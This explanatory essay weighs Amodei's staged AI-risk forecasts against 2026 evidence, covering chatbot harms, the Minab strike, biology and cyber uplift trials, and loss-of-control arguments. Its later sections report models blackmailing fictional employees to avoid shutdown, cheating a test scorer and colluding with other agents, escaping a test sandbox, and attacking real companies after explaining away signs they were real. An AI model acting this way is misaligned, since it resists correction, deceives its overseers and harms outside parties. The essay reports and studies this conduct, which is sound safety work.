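The firm calls this a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are false. A model that answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest would give 59 false answers. A model that answers only 400 correctly and guesses wrongly on 11% of the rest would give 66. The first model has a much higher hallucination rate but gives users slightly fewer false answers, because it answers more questions correctly.

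Still, a user who asks something the model doesn't know would much rather have the second one. The two titles also show that guessing doesn't simply fall as models improve, since the firm ranked a model with a rate of 11% first in October and one with 59% second in November. How readily a model admits ignorance seems to depend a good deal on how its developer trains it.

Such errors can be dangerous when the user has power. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) mentions a US special operations analyst whose chatbot invented a cargo of nuclear weapon components on a Chinese-flagged ship bound for Iran. The US military nearly boarded the ship.

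### What the 2023 list left out

Amodei introduced his short-term examples with "things like", so he wasn't claiming that the list was complete. It omits a present harm that is now in the courts. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI over what ChatGPT says to young or vulnerable people.

The states argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). They also accuse the chatbot of coaching people to kill themselves. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encouraged teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discouraged them from telling their parents, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*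 (2026).

This harm doesn't fit under bias or misinformation. A chatbot that agrees with a paranoid user may say false things, but the user also comes back every day, trusts the chatbot like a friend, and may stop talking to people who would disagree. The user could still be worse off even if someone corrected every false claim in the conversation.

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, that no system can be perfect, and that it would keep adding safeguards. In August it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, with parental controls and stronger limits on subjects such as suicide. Fortune notes that all of the incidents in the suits may predate it. The states answer that the new version may be no safer, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media has said that some of the teen version's protections don't work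 as intended.

The claims in the suits are still allegations. They rest on consumer protection law, so a central question will be whether OpenAI misled people about how safe ChatGPT was. How often ChatGPT harms people is a separate question, and we can't infer the rate from a long list of terrible cases when so many people use the product. OpenAI also faces suits from Florida, filed in June, and British Columbia, filed in September, as well as dozens of private suits.

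The complaints also cover more than one tier. They describe harm to teenagers, but they also accuse OpenAI of creating AI agents that hacked other companies, and Idaho's refers to "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". Whether everyday harms could accumulate into anything like that is a separate question.

### The strike on a school in Minab

The use of AI in war suggests that first-tier harms can be severe, even though it is the later tiers that are described in terms of mass destruction and extinction. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. The strike killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Torpey gives the number of children as at least 123.

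US forces were choosing targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, software from the company Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources and uses AI to speed up targeting. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Torpey summarises what officials told Bloomberg about an unreleased Pentagon review, and their account goes roughly as follows:

1. US databases listed the compound as a military site. By 2017, new walls and separate entrances appear to have cut the school off from the neighbouring base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings.
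2. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 and recorded them, but in a system with no connection to the main targeting database.
3. Staff fed the site into Maven with other candidates, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Maven had cut some of this work from hours to minutes.
4. Some users expected Maven to flag outdated or contradictory records. It is not clear why they thought it would.
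5. Nobody from the military's civilian harm teams reviewed the site. US Central Command, which ran the operation, had cut its own team from ten people to one.

The officials named overreliance on Maven as one of three failures, along with bad intelligence and outdated imagery. A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company isn't responsible for the data that goes into Maven or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence the software was to blame. After the strike, Palantir added features that check the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies.

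Some earlier reporting supports Palantir. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people rather than AI. In one sense they must be right, because the software could not identify a school missing from its data, and a person working from the same database could have made the same mistake. But this doesn't quite answer the officials' point that people checked less because they trusted the software to check for them, and had less time because it produced targets so quickly.

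Reports also differ on the role of Claude, Anthropic's model, in targeting. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Claude was built into Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* states that a chatbot like Claude apparently played no decisive role in choosing targets. Both could be true if Claude suggested targets and other parts of the process determined the final selection, but nobody has published the records that would show this.

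The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Without them, outsiders can't tell what Maven showed its users about the school, whether anyone questioned the recommendation, or whether the strike would have gone ahead without AI. President Trump initially blamed Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack.

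One case can't show whether AI makes war more or less deadly for civilians overall. In 1988, an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner without using AI, killing 290 people. Supporters of AI targeting say that it reduces such errors, but Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The rise in deaths doesn't prove that AI was the cause, because the kind of war being fought may also have changed. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a person or a machine decides.

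### Capability, training and use

In the staged account, each kind of harm comes from rising capability, but hiring bias seems to depend more on training. OpenAI's models favoured White names by 2.12 points in 2023 and Black names by 0.61 points in 2024, and showed no clear gap in 2026. Gao and colleagues think the likely reason is a change in post-training, the stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text. They didn't test this directly. If they are right, developers can reduce this kind of bias without waiting for a more capable model, but they can also overcorrect.

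Persuasion increases with scale, but slowly. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that ten times as much computation in training adds about 1.6 points. The growth rates Amodei gave the Senate multiply to between 32-fold and 400-fold over two years, which would add roughly 2 to 4 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, released about seven months apart and apparently equal in size, differed by 3.5 points because of their post-training. Training aimed at persuasion made a model small enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as the earlier version. The newest models in these experiments date from the first half of 2025, so the trend may have changed since.

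The most visible growth has been in the use of AI. Campaigns went from spending almost nothing on AI-made ads to $187 million in one election cycle, and the US military added AI to its process for choosing bombing targets. Capability still matters, because better models made both uses more attractive, but people also had to decide to use them and how much to check their output. More capable software could even have helped in Minab, where the school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps. Features that Palantir added afterwards have reportedly already caught some anomalies.

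## Misuse of science and engineering: the medium-term tier

The medium-term tier is the easiest part of the staged account to check, because Amodei gave it a date. In his July 2023 Senate testimony, he placed it two to three years away, which means between July 2025 and July 2026. That period has ended, and researchers now have a fair amount of evidence about how much AI helps people who want to misuse science.

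### Skill and motive

People with the skill to kill on a huge scale seldom want to, and Amodei fears that AI will give that skill to people who do. In his 2026 essay, he argues that anyone able to release a plague is probably a highly trained biologist with a promising career, a stable character and a lot to lose. A disturbed loner may manage a shooting but probably can't make a biological weapon.

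There have been exceptions. Bruce Ivins, an American biodefence researcher, seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001, and the cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Amodei points out that neither used a disease that spreads from person to person, and thinks doing so was beyond even them.

A powerful AI could remove this protection by guiding an ordinary person through the work for weeks or months and helping whenever something went wrong. Amodei compares this to technical support for someone who is bad with computers. If that is the danger, we can't learn much about it from an AI's exam results. Researchers have to find out whether unskilled people get further with the AI than without it.

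### The 2023 forecast

Amodei based the forecast on a six-month biology study by Anthropic. Some steps in using biology to cause harm require knowledge that people can't find on Google or in textbooks, and the researchers wanted to know whether AI models could supply it. Amodei said the models of 2023 could fill in some of these steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from this, he saw a "substantial risk" that models without safeguards would fill in all the missing pieces within two to three years.

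Moving from some of the steps to all of them is a big jump, because a project with one unsolved step still fails. A model could therefore improve a great deal on average without giving anyone a weapon. Outsiders also could not check the starting point, because Amodei described the findings only in very general terms and offered senators the rest in a private briefing. He added, more tentatively, that Anthropic suspected similar misuse might be possible in cybersecurity, chemistry and nuclear technology.

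### What uplift measures

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much AI increases a person's chance of completing a task, compared with the same person using other tools. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the word also covers beneficial gains, so the same uplift could help a student or a terrorist.

Uplift is usually given as a ratio, which is hard to interpret without the baseline. If AI raises someone's chance of success from 10% to 25%, that is a factor of 2.5 and a gain of 15 percentage points. A rise from 0.1% to 0.25% is also a factor of 2.5, but it adds only 0.15 percentage points, and the person still almost certainly fails.

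Even so, an increase of 0.15 percentage points could matter if enough people try. With 1,000 attempts, the expected number of successes would rise from 1 to 2.5, but with ten it would rise only from 0.01 to 0.025. To estimate the risk from uplift, we need to know the baseline success rate and how many people make a serious attempt, and nobody knows the second number.

The choice of comparison also matters. Most studies compare people who have AI with people who have only the internet. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a small trial that instead compared the company's new model with Kimi K3, an existing model. This makes sense if the company wants to know how much danger its own release adds. But if every developer makes the same kind of comparison, five successive releases that are each only 1.2 times as helpful as the last will together multiply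 the help by about 2.5, even though no single release will look like much of a problem.

### Early results on paper

The first well-known studies found little effect from AI assistance. In January 2024, the research organisation RAND reported no statistically significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with a chatbot and those written with the internet alone. OpenAI reported the same month that GPT-4 gave biologists and students small gains in accuracy that were not statistically significant. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 Anthropic trial of Claude 3, with 30 experts, that also found no significant uplift.

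Amodei writes that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements instead showed models "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas, and that the company therefore released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. The table in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* gives factors of 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for the smaller Sonnet 4.

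"Likelihood of success" overstates what the trials tested. Participants wrote plans and graders scored them, so the figures measure improvement in the plans, and a plan that scores 2.53 times as high doesn't make an attacker 2.53 times as likely to succeed. The trials were also small. Still, a company has little commercial reason to exaggerate its product's danger when the result obliges it to pay for more safeguards.

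An independent study soon found large gains in computer-based work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people with little or no biology experience difficult problems from eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Some had access to several leading models from 2025, while the others had only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest tasks.

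The reported figure that people with AI were 4.16 times more accurate is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to over 17%, roughly three and a half times as high. That is still a large effect, and the novices with AI did better than the experts on three of the four sets of tasks that experts had also attempted without AI.

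The models often did better alone than when novices used them. The novices ignored good answers or didn't know what to ask for. This suggests that more skilled users could have got more out of the same models, and that studies of novices may understate what AI can contribute.

### Novices in a laboratory

None of this shows what happens when someone has to do the work by hand. According to METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but nobody knew whether a novice could turn those answers into results. Researchers ran a laboratory trial to find out.

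*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. Half could use AI and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. Both groups worked without instruction for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that together model the making of a virus. The AI models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous biology switched off. The people who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

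Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Nine successes in total are too few to make this difference meaningful.

The AI group did look better on other measures. More of them completed a basic task of keeping cells alive, and they were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI would multiply a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowers the chance of success, to 2.62.

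| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology problems on a screen (Zhang and colleagues) | about 5% | over 17% | about 3.5 | about 12 points |
| Keeping cells alive (Hong and colleagues) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 | 13.5 points |
| All three core laboratory tasks (Hong and colleagues) | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | −1.4 points |

AI added about the same number of percentage points in the first two rows, but the ratio is almost three times as large on the screen because so few people succeeded there without AI.

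The laboratory trial does not rule out that AI helps. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but so few people in either group finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The results do make a very large effect unlikely, at least for novices using the models of mid-2025.

Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, those who had AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

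*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to see where people had failed in a task that required them to choose materials and a method before doing the practical work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, of whom only 12 went on to succeed. This made poor manual skill look like the main obstacle.

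But many of those people had requested both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had made a workable choice of both materials and method in their last attempt. The success rate in the practical part could therefore have been as high as 41% (12 in 29), rather than the apparent 21% (12 in 56). Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the other participants might have failed anyway.

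The AI had often given people bad advice about the choice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. So the result was reassuring partly because of errors that developers have since corrected, and it probably went out of date within about a year.

### What the 2026 models can do

The laboratory trial ran from late June to late August 2025, so it tested the models available at the start of Amodei's forecast period. The best evidence for the end of the period comes from developers.

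Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 and judged that it could help with known biological and chemical weapons but fell short of what someone would need to develop new ones. In one trial, five teams tried to plan a catastrophic biological attack. Each had a biologist, someone with operational experience and someone skilled at using AI. The teams reported moderate to high uplift for most parts of the work, but experts found critical gaps in every plan.

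In a harmless exercise, six pairs, each made up of a biologist and an AI specialist, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. Two of the pairs with a general microbiologist beat all three pairs with a plant disease specialist. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

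There were only six pairs, and designing a defence on paper isn't the same as making a weapon. But the results suggest that for some planning work, access to the model mattered more than years of specialist training. The model also produced overconfident plans, invented data and sometimes gave different estimates of the same quantity, and a user with little knowledge would struggle to notice these serious mistakes.

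Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that a later version, Mythos 5.1, "could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background" make a known weapon. That is a much weaker claim than saying the model could fill in all the missing pieces. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, comes closer to the stronger claim, citing work in which leading models could accurately guide a user through recreating a live virus. Accurate guidance is one of the things the laboratory trial found lacking in 2025, but nobody has published a large trial in which novices follow a 2026 model's guidance.

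### The sceptics' objections

In 2023 many sceptics said that chatbots added nothing because the information was already online. Amodei replies that this was never true of certain key steps or of much practical know-how, and that by the end of 2023 models were already going beyond Google for some steps. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues is better evidence against the sceptics. Everyone in it had the internet, but the people without AI still got only about 5% of the answers right, which suggests that online information is not much use to people who can't find or recognise it.

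In the laboratory, though, novices in 2025 completed the core tasks about as well with the internet as with AI. Some of the skills they needed were easier to learn by watching a person. The objection was partly right about physical work with the models of that time, but wrong as a general claim.

A stronger objection is that knowledge is not the same as hands-on skill. Biologists call this skill "tacit knowledge", which people pick up by practice and find hard to put into words. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, answer that the term covers very different abilities. A beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but learning to diagnose experimental failures that nobody has documented takes years. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills.

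The laboratory trial partly supports each side. More than half of the participants without AI kept cells alive, which the researchers had expected to be hard without a teacher. This supports Jia and colleagues. But about 94% of all participants failed to complete the three core tasks, even though they had a fully equipped laboratory, a list of available materials and tasks already divided up for them, all of which a real attacker would have to arrange. Inexperience was clearly still a serious obstacle in 2025, even if some of the difficulty came from not knowing what to do rather than from poor manual skill.

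Others say that society can stop weapons at other points, for example by making companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders. Amodei supports such screening but notes that no US federal rule requires it. He cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing a dangerous sequence.

Amodei thinks the best objection is that few attackers want to carry out a biological attack. Such an attack could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people, and doesn't match the military fantasies of many violent individuals. It also takes months of patient work, even with help. Most disturbed people may lack that patience, in which case the people AI would help most are also the least likely to finish.

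Amodei calls this "very flimsy protection". Motives can change, and ideological terrorists have spent long periods preparing attacks, as the 9/11 hijackers did. He also thinks that across millions of people and several years, even a very rare motive is likely to appear at least once, which would be enough.

He is right that the motive is rare rather than absent, but the objection does weaken the link between uplift and risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. That increase is serious but much smaller than the uplift itself, perhaps because the forecasters expected most people with the new ability never to use it.

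In September 2026, Anthropic gave some evidence about who might misuse AI for biological weapons work. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported such work, and Anthropic blocked them. These cases don't establish that any of the scientists meant harm. They are notable because they involved scientists, while Amodei's argument is mainly about untrained people.

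*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university biology may gain more from AI than complete novices, because they can ask better questions and spot wrong answers. If this is right, moderately skilled people may become dangerous sooner than loners who know nothing, because they have less to learn, although there are fewer of them.

### Cyberattacks came first

The clearest evidence of medium-term misuse is in cybersecurity, although Amodei's main worry in 2023 was biology. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in for a few important decisions. The attackers broke into only a few of their targets, and Claude sometimes reported stolen passwords that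 didn't work.

This was real misuse within the forecast period by people with a clear motive. But a state-backed group already has skilled hackers, so the case is poor evidence that AI turns amateurs into experts. The main benefit to the group was probably that a few people could attack many targets at once.

AI systems then improved quickly. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, according to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* described the model as proof that AI posed "very real risks to cybersecurity", including to banks and critical infrastructure.

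The same model found a serious weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Digital signatures let a computer check who sent a message or a piece of software, and HAWK was a candidate for a US standard that would resist attacks by future quantum computers. Experts had examined it for two years. Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

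Cryptographers usually measure a key's strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the work an attacker must do. Halving the strength from 128 bits to 64 would therefore make an attack 2⁶⁴ times easier, or about 18 billion billion times. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, September 2026) reports that HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day. Nobody had deployed it, so the discovery protected people. If a criminal had used the same ability on a scheme already in service, it would have been a disaster.

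In December 2026, the UK institute published results from tests on a much harder simulated company network called Zero Energy. It had stronger defences than the network in April, and its designers had not deliberately left a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every run they completed. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

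In Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168, which an individual attacker could afford. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9 notes that the network had no security team watching it, that a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start, and that the testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards. A member of the public can't expect to break into a company just by pointing the released version at it. Even so, Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their defences now.

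Cyber misuse probably matured first because the AI can do the whole job itself. A failed attempt costs a few dollars, and the model can detect the failure immediately and try again. In the biology trial, a person had to carry out the AI's advice by hand and often waited days to learn whether it had worked. Similarly, in the on-screen experiment, the models often did better alone than with a novice.

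### How much of the forecast came true

Amodei was right that AI would become much better at science and engineering in two to three years. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on a test of practical virology questions, compared with an average of 0.22 for human experts. Amodei was also right about cybersecurity, where he had only suspected that misuse might be possible. AI ran a real cyber campaign within the period, and by the end of the period models could attack a simulated company network from start to finish.

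The central claim about biology is harder to judge. Nobody has publicly shown that AI can fill in all the missing pieces for an untrained person. The laboratory trial is evidence that it could not in the summer of 2025, and Anthropic's teams still had critical gaps in their plans in June 2026. But AI now gives novices a large advantage in on-screen work, and Anthropic believes its best models can help people with basic technical training make known weapons. That is much more than the incomplete and unreliable help AI gave in 2023.

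Amodei's later statements suggest that biological risks are developing a little more slowly than he predicted. In January 2026 he wrote that models were "likely now approaching the point" where, without safeguards, they could help someone with a science degree outside biology through the whole process. In June, a month before the forecast period ended, he wrote that biological risks "may soon follow" the cyber risks of Mythos Preview.

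The forecast also assumed that nobody would put effective safeguards in place. Some developers have since added safeguards, but their quality is uneven. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants said they had little difficulty getting information with potential for misuse, although the models had safeguards. Blocking all such information would also hinder ordinary biologists, so the result doesn't show that the same people could have got help with a weapon.

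On present evidence, the forecast was right about cyberattacks and partly right about biology, though it probably predicted too early what untrained people could do. A laboratory trial with 2026 models could change this assessment in either direction. Reflection reports in *Beam Model Technical Report* that it has begun laboratory trials for its more capable models.

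## Autonomy and the loss of human agency: the long-term tier

Amodei gave no date for the long-term tier, so nobody can test it by date as they can with biological misuse. It is still possible to check whether the steps that would lead to it have begun, though this takes care because "agency" and "locked out" each have more than one meaning.

### Two kinds of agency

Amodei used "agency" to mean a machine's ability to act, while Rogelberg used it to mean people's power to decide what happens to them, and the two can change independently.

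A warehouse robot that plans its own route has some machine agency, but the manager loses no control as long as she can change the plan or stop the robot. A program that scores loan applications has no such agency because it only produces a number, but applicants still lose their say over something important if the bank's staff must follow the score and nobody will hear an appeal.

Tests of what an AI can do by itself measure only the AI's agency. To find out whether people are losing their own agency, we have to look at who can overrule a system and whether they ever do.

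### Three ways to be locked out

Fortune's phrase about "locking humans out of systems" could describe at least three situations:

- **Nobody can stop the system.** Suppose an AI has copied itself onto computers in several countries. Its developer can switch off its own data centre, but the copies keep running.
- **The operators lose access.** An AI that runs a small firm changes the passwords, much as in Logan Graham's story about the business owner. The owner can't get in, but the company that hosts the software can still turn it off.
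- **People keep access but can't judge the system's work or do without it.** In his 2026 essay, Amodei writes that some of the strongest engineers he has met now hand over almost all their coding to AI. Suppose a hospital gets its software this way, and ten years later nobody on the staff understands it. They have every password and could switch it off this afternoon, but then the hospital would stop working.

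Only the first case is a loss of control in the full sense. The hospital's problem can arise without a hostile machine or a dramatic event, and it resembles what some researchers call gradual disempowerment. The staff can already turn the system off, so an off switch wouldn't solve the problem.

### The argument in four premises

The usual argument for loss of control is a chain of claims. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) examines a six-step version by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which starts from the claim that powerful AI agents will be feasible by 2070 and ends with humanity permanently disempowered. A shorter version has four premises, each with an obvious objection.

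| Premise | Objection |
|---|---|
| People will give AI systems long tasks and real access to the world. | Access is a choice, and people can withhold it. |
| Some of these systems will pursue aims that nobody intended. | Small errors in a system's aims are common, but errors large enough to threaten humanity may be very rare. |
| People will fail to notice or correct this in time. | Developers test models before release and can monitor them afterwards. |
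| The failure can grow until people can't recover from it. | People control the hardware, and other AI systems could help to stop one that misbehaves. |

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If each had a 50% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be about 6%. At 80% each, it would be about 41%. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but two people who differ only moderately about each premise can still disagree widely about the conclusion.

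As of the end of 2026, there is little doubt about the first premise. AI systems now complete much longer tasks than they did in 2023, and developers routinely connect them to the internet and to other software. People can still withhold access, but only if they do it competently. In several of the incidents described below, a model reached the internet because somebody set up a test incorrectly.

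### Would an AI seek power?

Hardly anyone disputes that AI systems sometimes learn the wrong aim. Thorstad mentions one that was rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, then began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Developers can't write down everything they want, so they reward a rough substitute, which the system may learn to pursue instead.

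The argument that moves from the bucket example to catastrophe usually relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that some things, such as money, computing power and staying switched on, are useful for almost any goal, so AI systems with very different goals would all pursue them. Thorstad discusses a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues that is meant to make this idea precise.

In a simple example, a machine can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which leaves three others open. If we rank the four outcomes at random, the best one is among those three 75% of the time, so the machine does better by staying on for most possible goals.

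Thorstad's reply is that this kind of argument runs together three claims of very different strength:

1. **Goal Realization:** power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals.
2. **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
3. **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

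The toy case supports only Goal Realization. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument for catastrophe needs the last claim, and a slightly wrong aim isn't enough to support it. An AI that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, meaning its aims would differ from what people want, but harmless. To be dangerous, an AI would have to be nearly indifferent to disempowering people, or care about something else enough to outweigh that harm.

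Thorstad doubts that training will produce errors that large in advanced systems. The agents in the tomato and key examples were very simple, whereas a language model has a good grasp of what people mean. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons.

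This test is weaker than the rest of his critique, because a model's answer to an ethical question may not predict what it does in the middle of a task. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 took part in price-fixing in a business simulation after describing the practice as unethical. But price-fixing is far less serious than disempowering humanity, and Thorstad's main point still holds. Nobody has shown that ordinary flaws like this grow into catastrophic ones.

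Amodei is much more worried than Thorstad, but he doesn't accept instrumental convergence as proof either. He also rejects the opposite view, that loss of control can't happen because developers train AI to do what people ask, and it has no more reason to turn on them than a robot vacuum cleaner does. He answers that AI companies have already seen deception, blackmail and cheating in their models, and that training is "more an art than a science".

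Those who hold the other position believe disaster is inevitable because training will always produce a drive for power. Amodei thinks they mistake a vague argument about incentives for a proof. They assume that a model pursues only one narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers find that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations from their training text.

His view lies between the two. Models develop strange behaviour for many reasons. Some of it will persist, and some of that will be destructive. A model might learn from science fiction that AIs rebel, or it might treat the world as a video game in which it has to defeat all the other players.

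Amodei's version doesn't depend on power being useful for most goals, so Thorstad's critique mostly doesn't apply to it. But it also lacks the general reason to expect danger that made the older argument so forceful. The "fraction" of behaviours he worries about could be one in a hundred or one in a billion, and only evidence about real models can narrow it down.

### Blackmail in the laboratory

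The best-known evidence comes from experiments in 2025 in which Anthropic told Claude that it was going to be shut down. Claude sometimes tried to blackmail the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown, and Rogelberg mentions threats to reveal that an engineer was having an affair. Amodei writes that leading models from all the other major developers often did the same when Anthropic tested them.

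Models from several companies will sometimes threaten people to avoid a shutdown, at least in fictional scenarios. This is better described as blackmail, which deliberately uses harm to get something, than as recklessness, which means carrying on despite a risk of harm. Nobody lost control of anything, since the engineer and the affair in the scenario were invented.

Critics argue that such experiments entrap the model, because researchers build a situation that practically calls for bad behaviour and then treat that behaviour as surprising. Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps, which developers may recognise only afterwards.

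In one experiment, Anthropic told Claude not to cheat but trained it in environments where cheating was possible. Anthropic used these environments for real training and had not invented them to provoke the model. Claude cheated, then began to behave destructively in other ways, as if it had decided that it was a "bad person". Anthropic solved the problem by telling Claude to cheat whenever it could, because this would help reveal flaws in the environments. Cheating then no longer led to the other bad behaviour.

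This is a convincing reason to run such experiments, but they don't show how often a model would blackmail someone in an ordinary office, where there may be no threat of shutdown and no secret to exploit.

### Tests that reached real companies

AI developers have found some evidence in incidents that nobody staged. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which should have been isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer.

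Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs for anything similar. It disclosed three cases on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and added a fourth in September. All four came from exercises in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic had also switched off its usual cyber safeguards, as it normally does for such tests.

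| Model | What it did | What it did about signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one, in four separate runs | Recognised in all four runs that the system was real, and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Explained the signs away, and carried on |
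| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually recognised that the target was real, and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it couldn't abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in the same depth |

The Mythos 5 case worries Anthropic most. Early in the run, the model wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. It also looked for money for a phone number it needed to open an account. This is instrumental convergence on a very small scale, since money is useful even for a hacking exercise. But the model sought only enough for the phone number, and it moved on when it couldn't get any.

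Anthropic ran several experiments to find out why the model carried on. In one, researchers showed each piece of evidence from the run in isolation to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly said so in about 1% of its steps.

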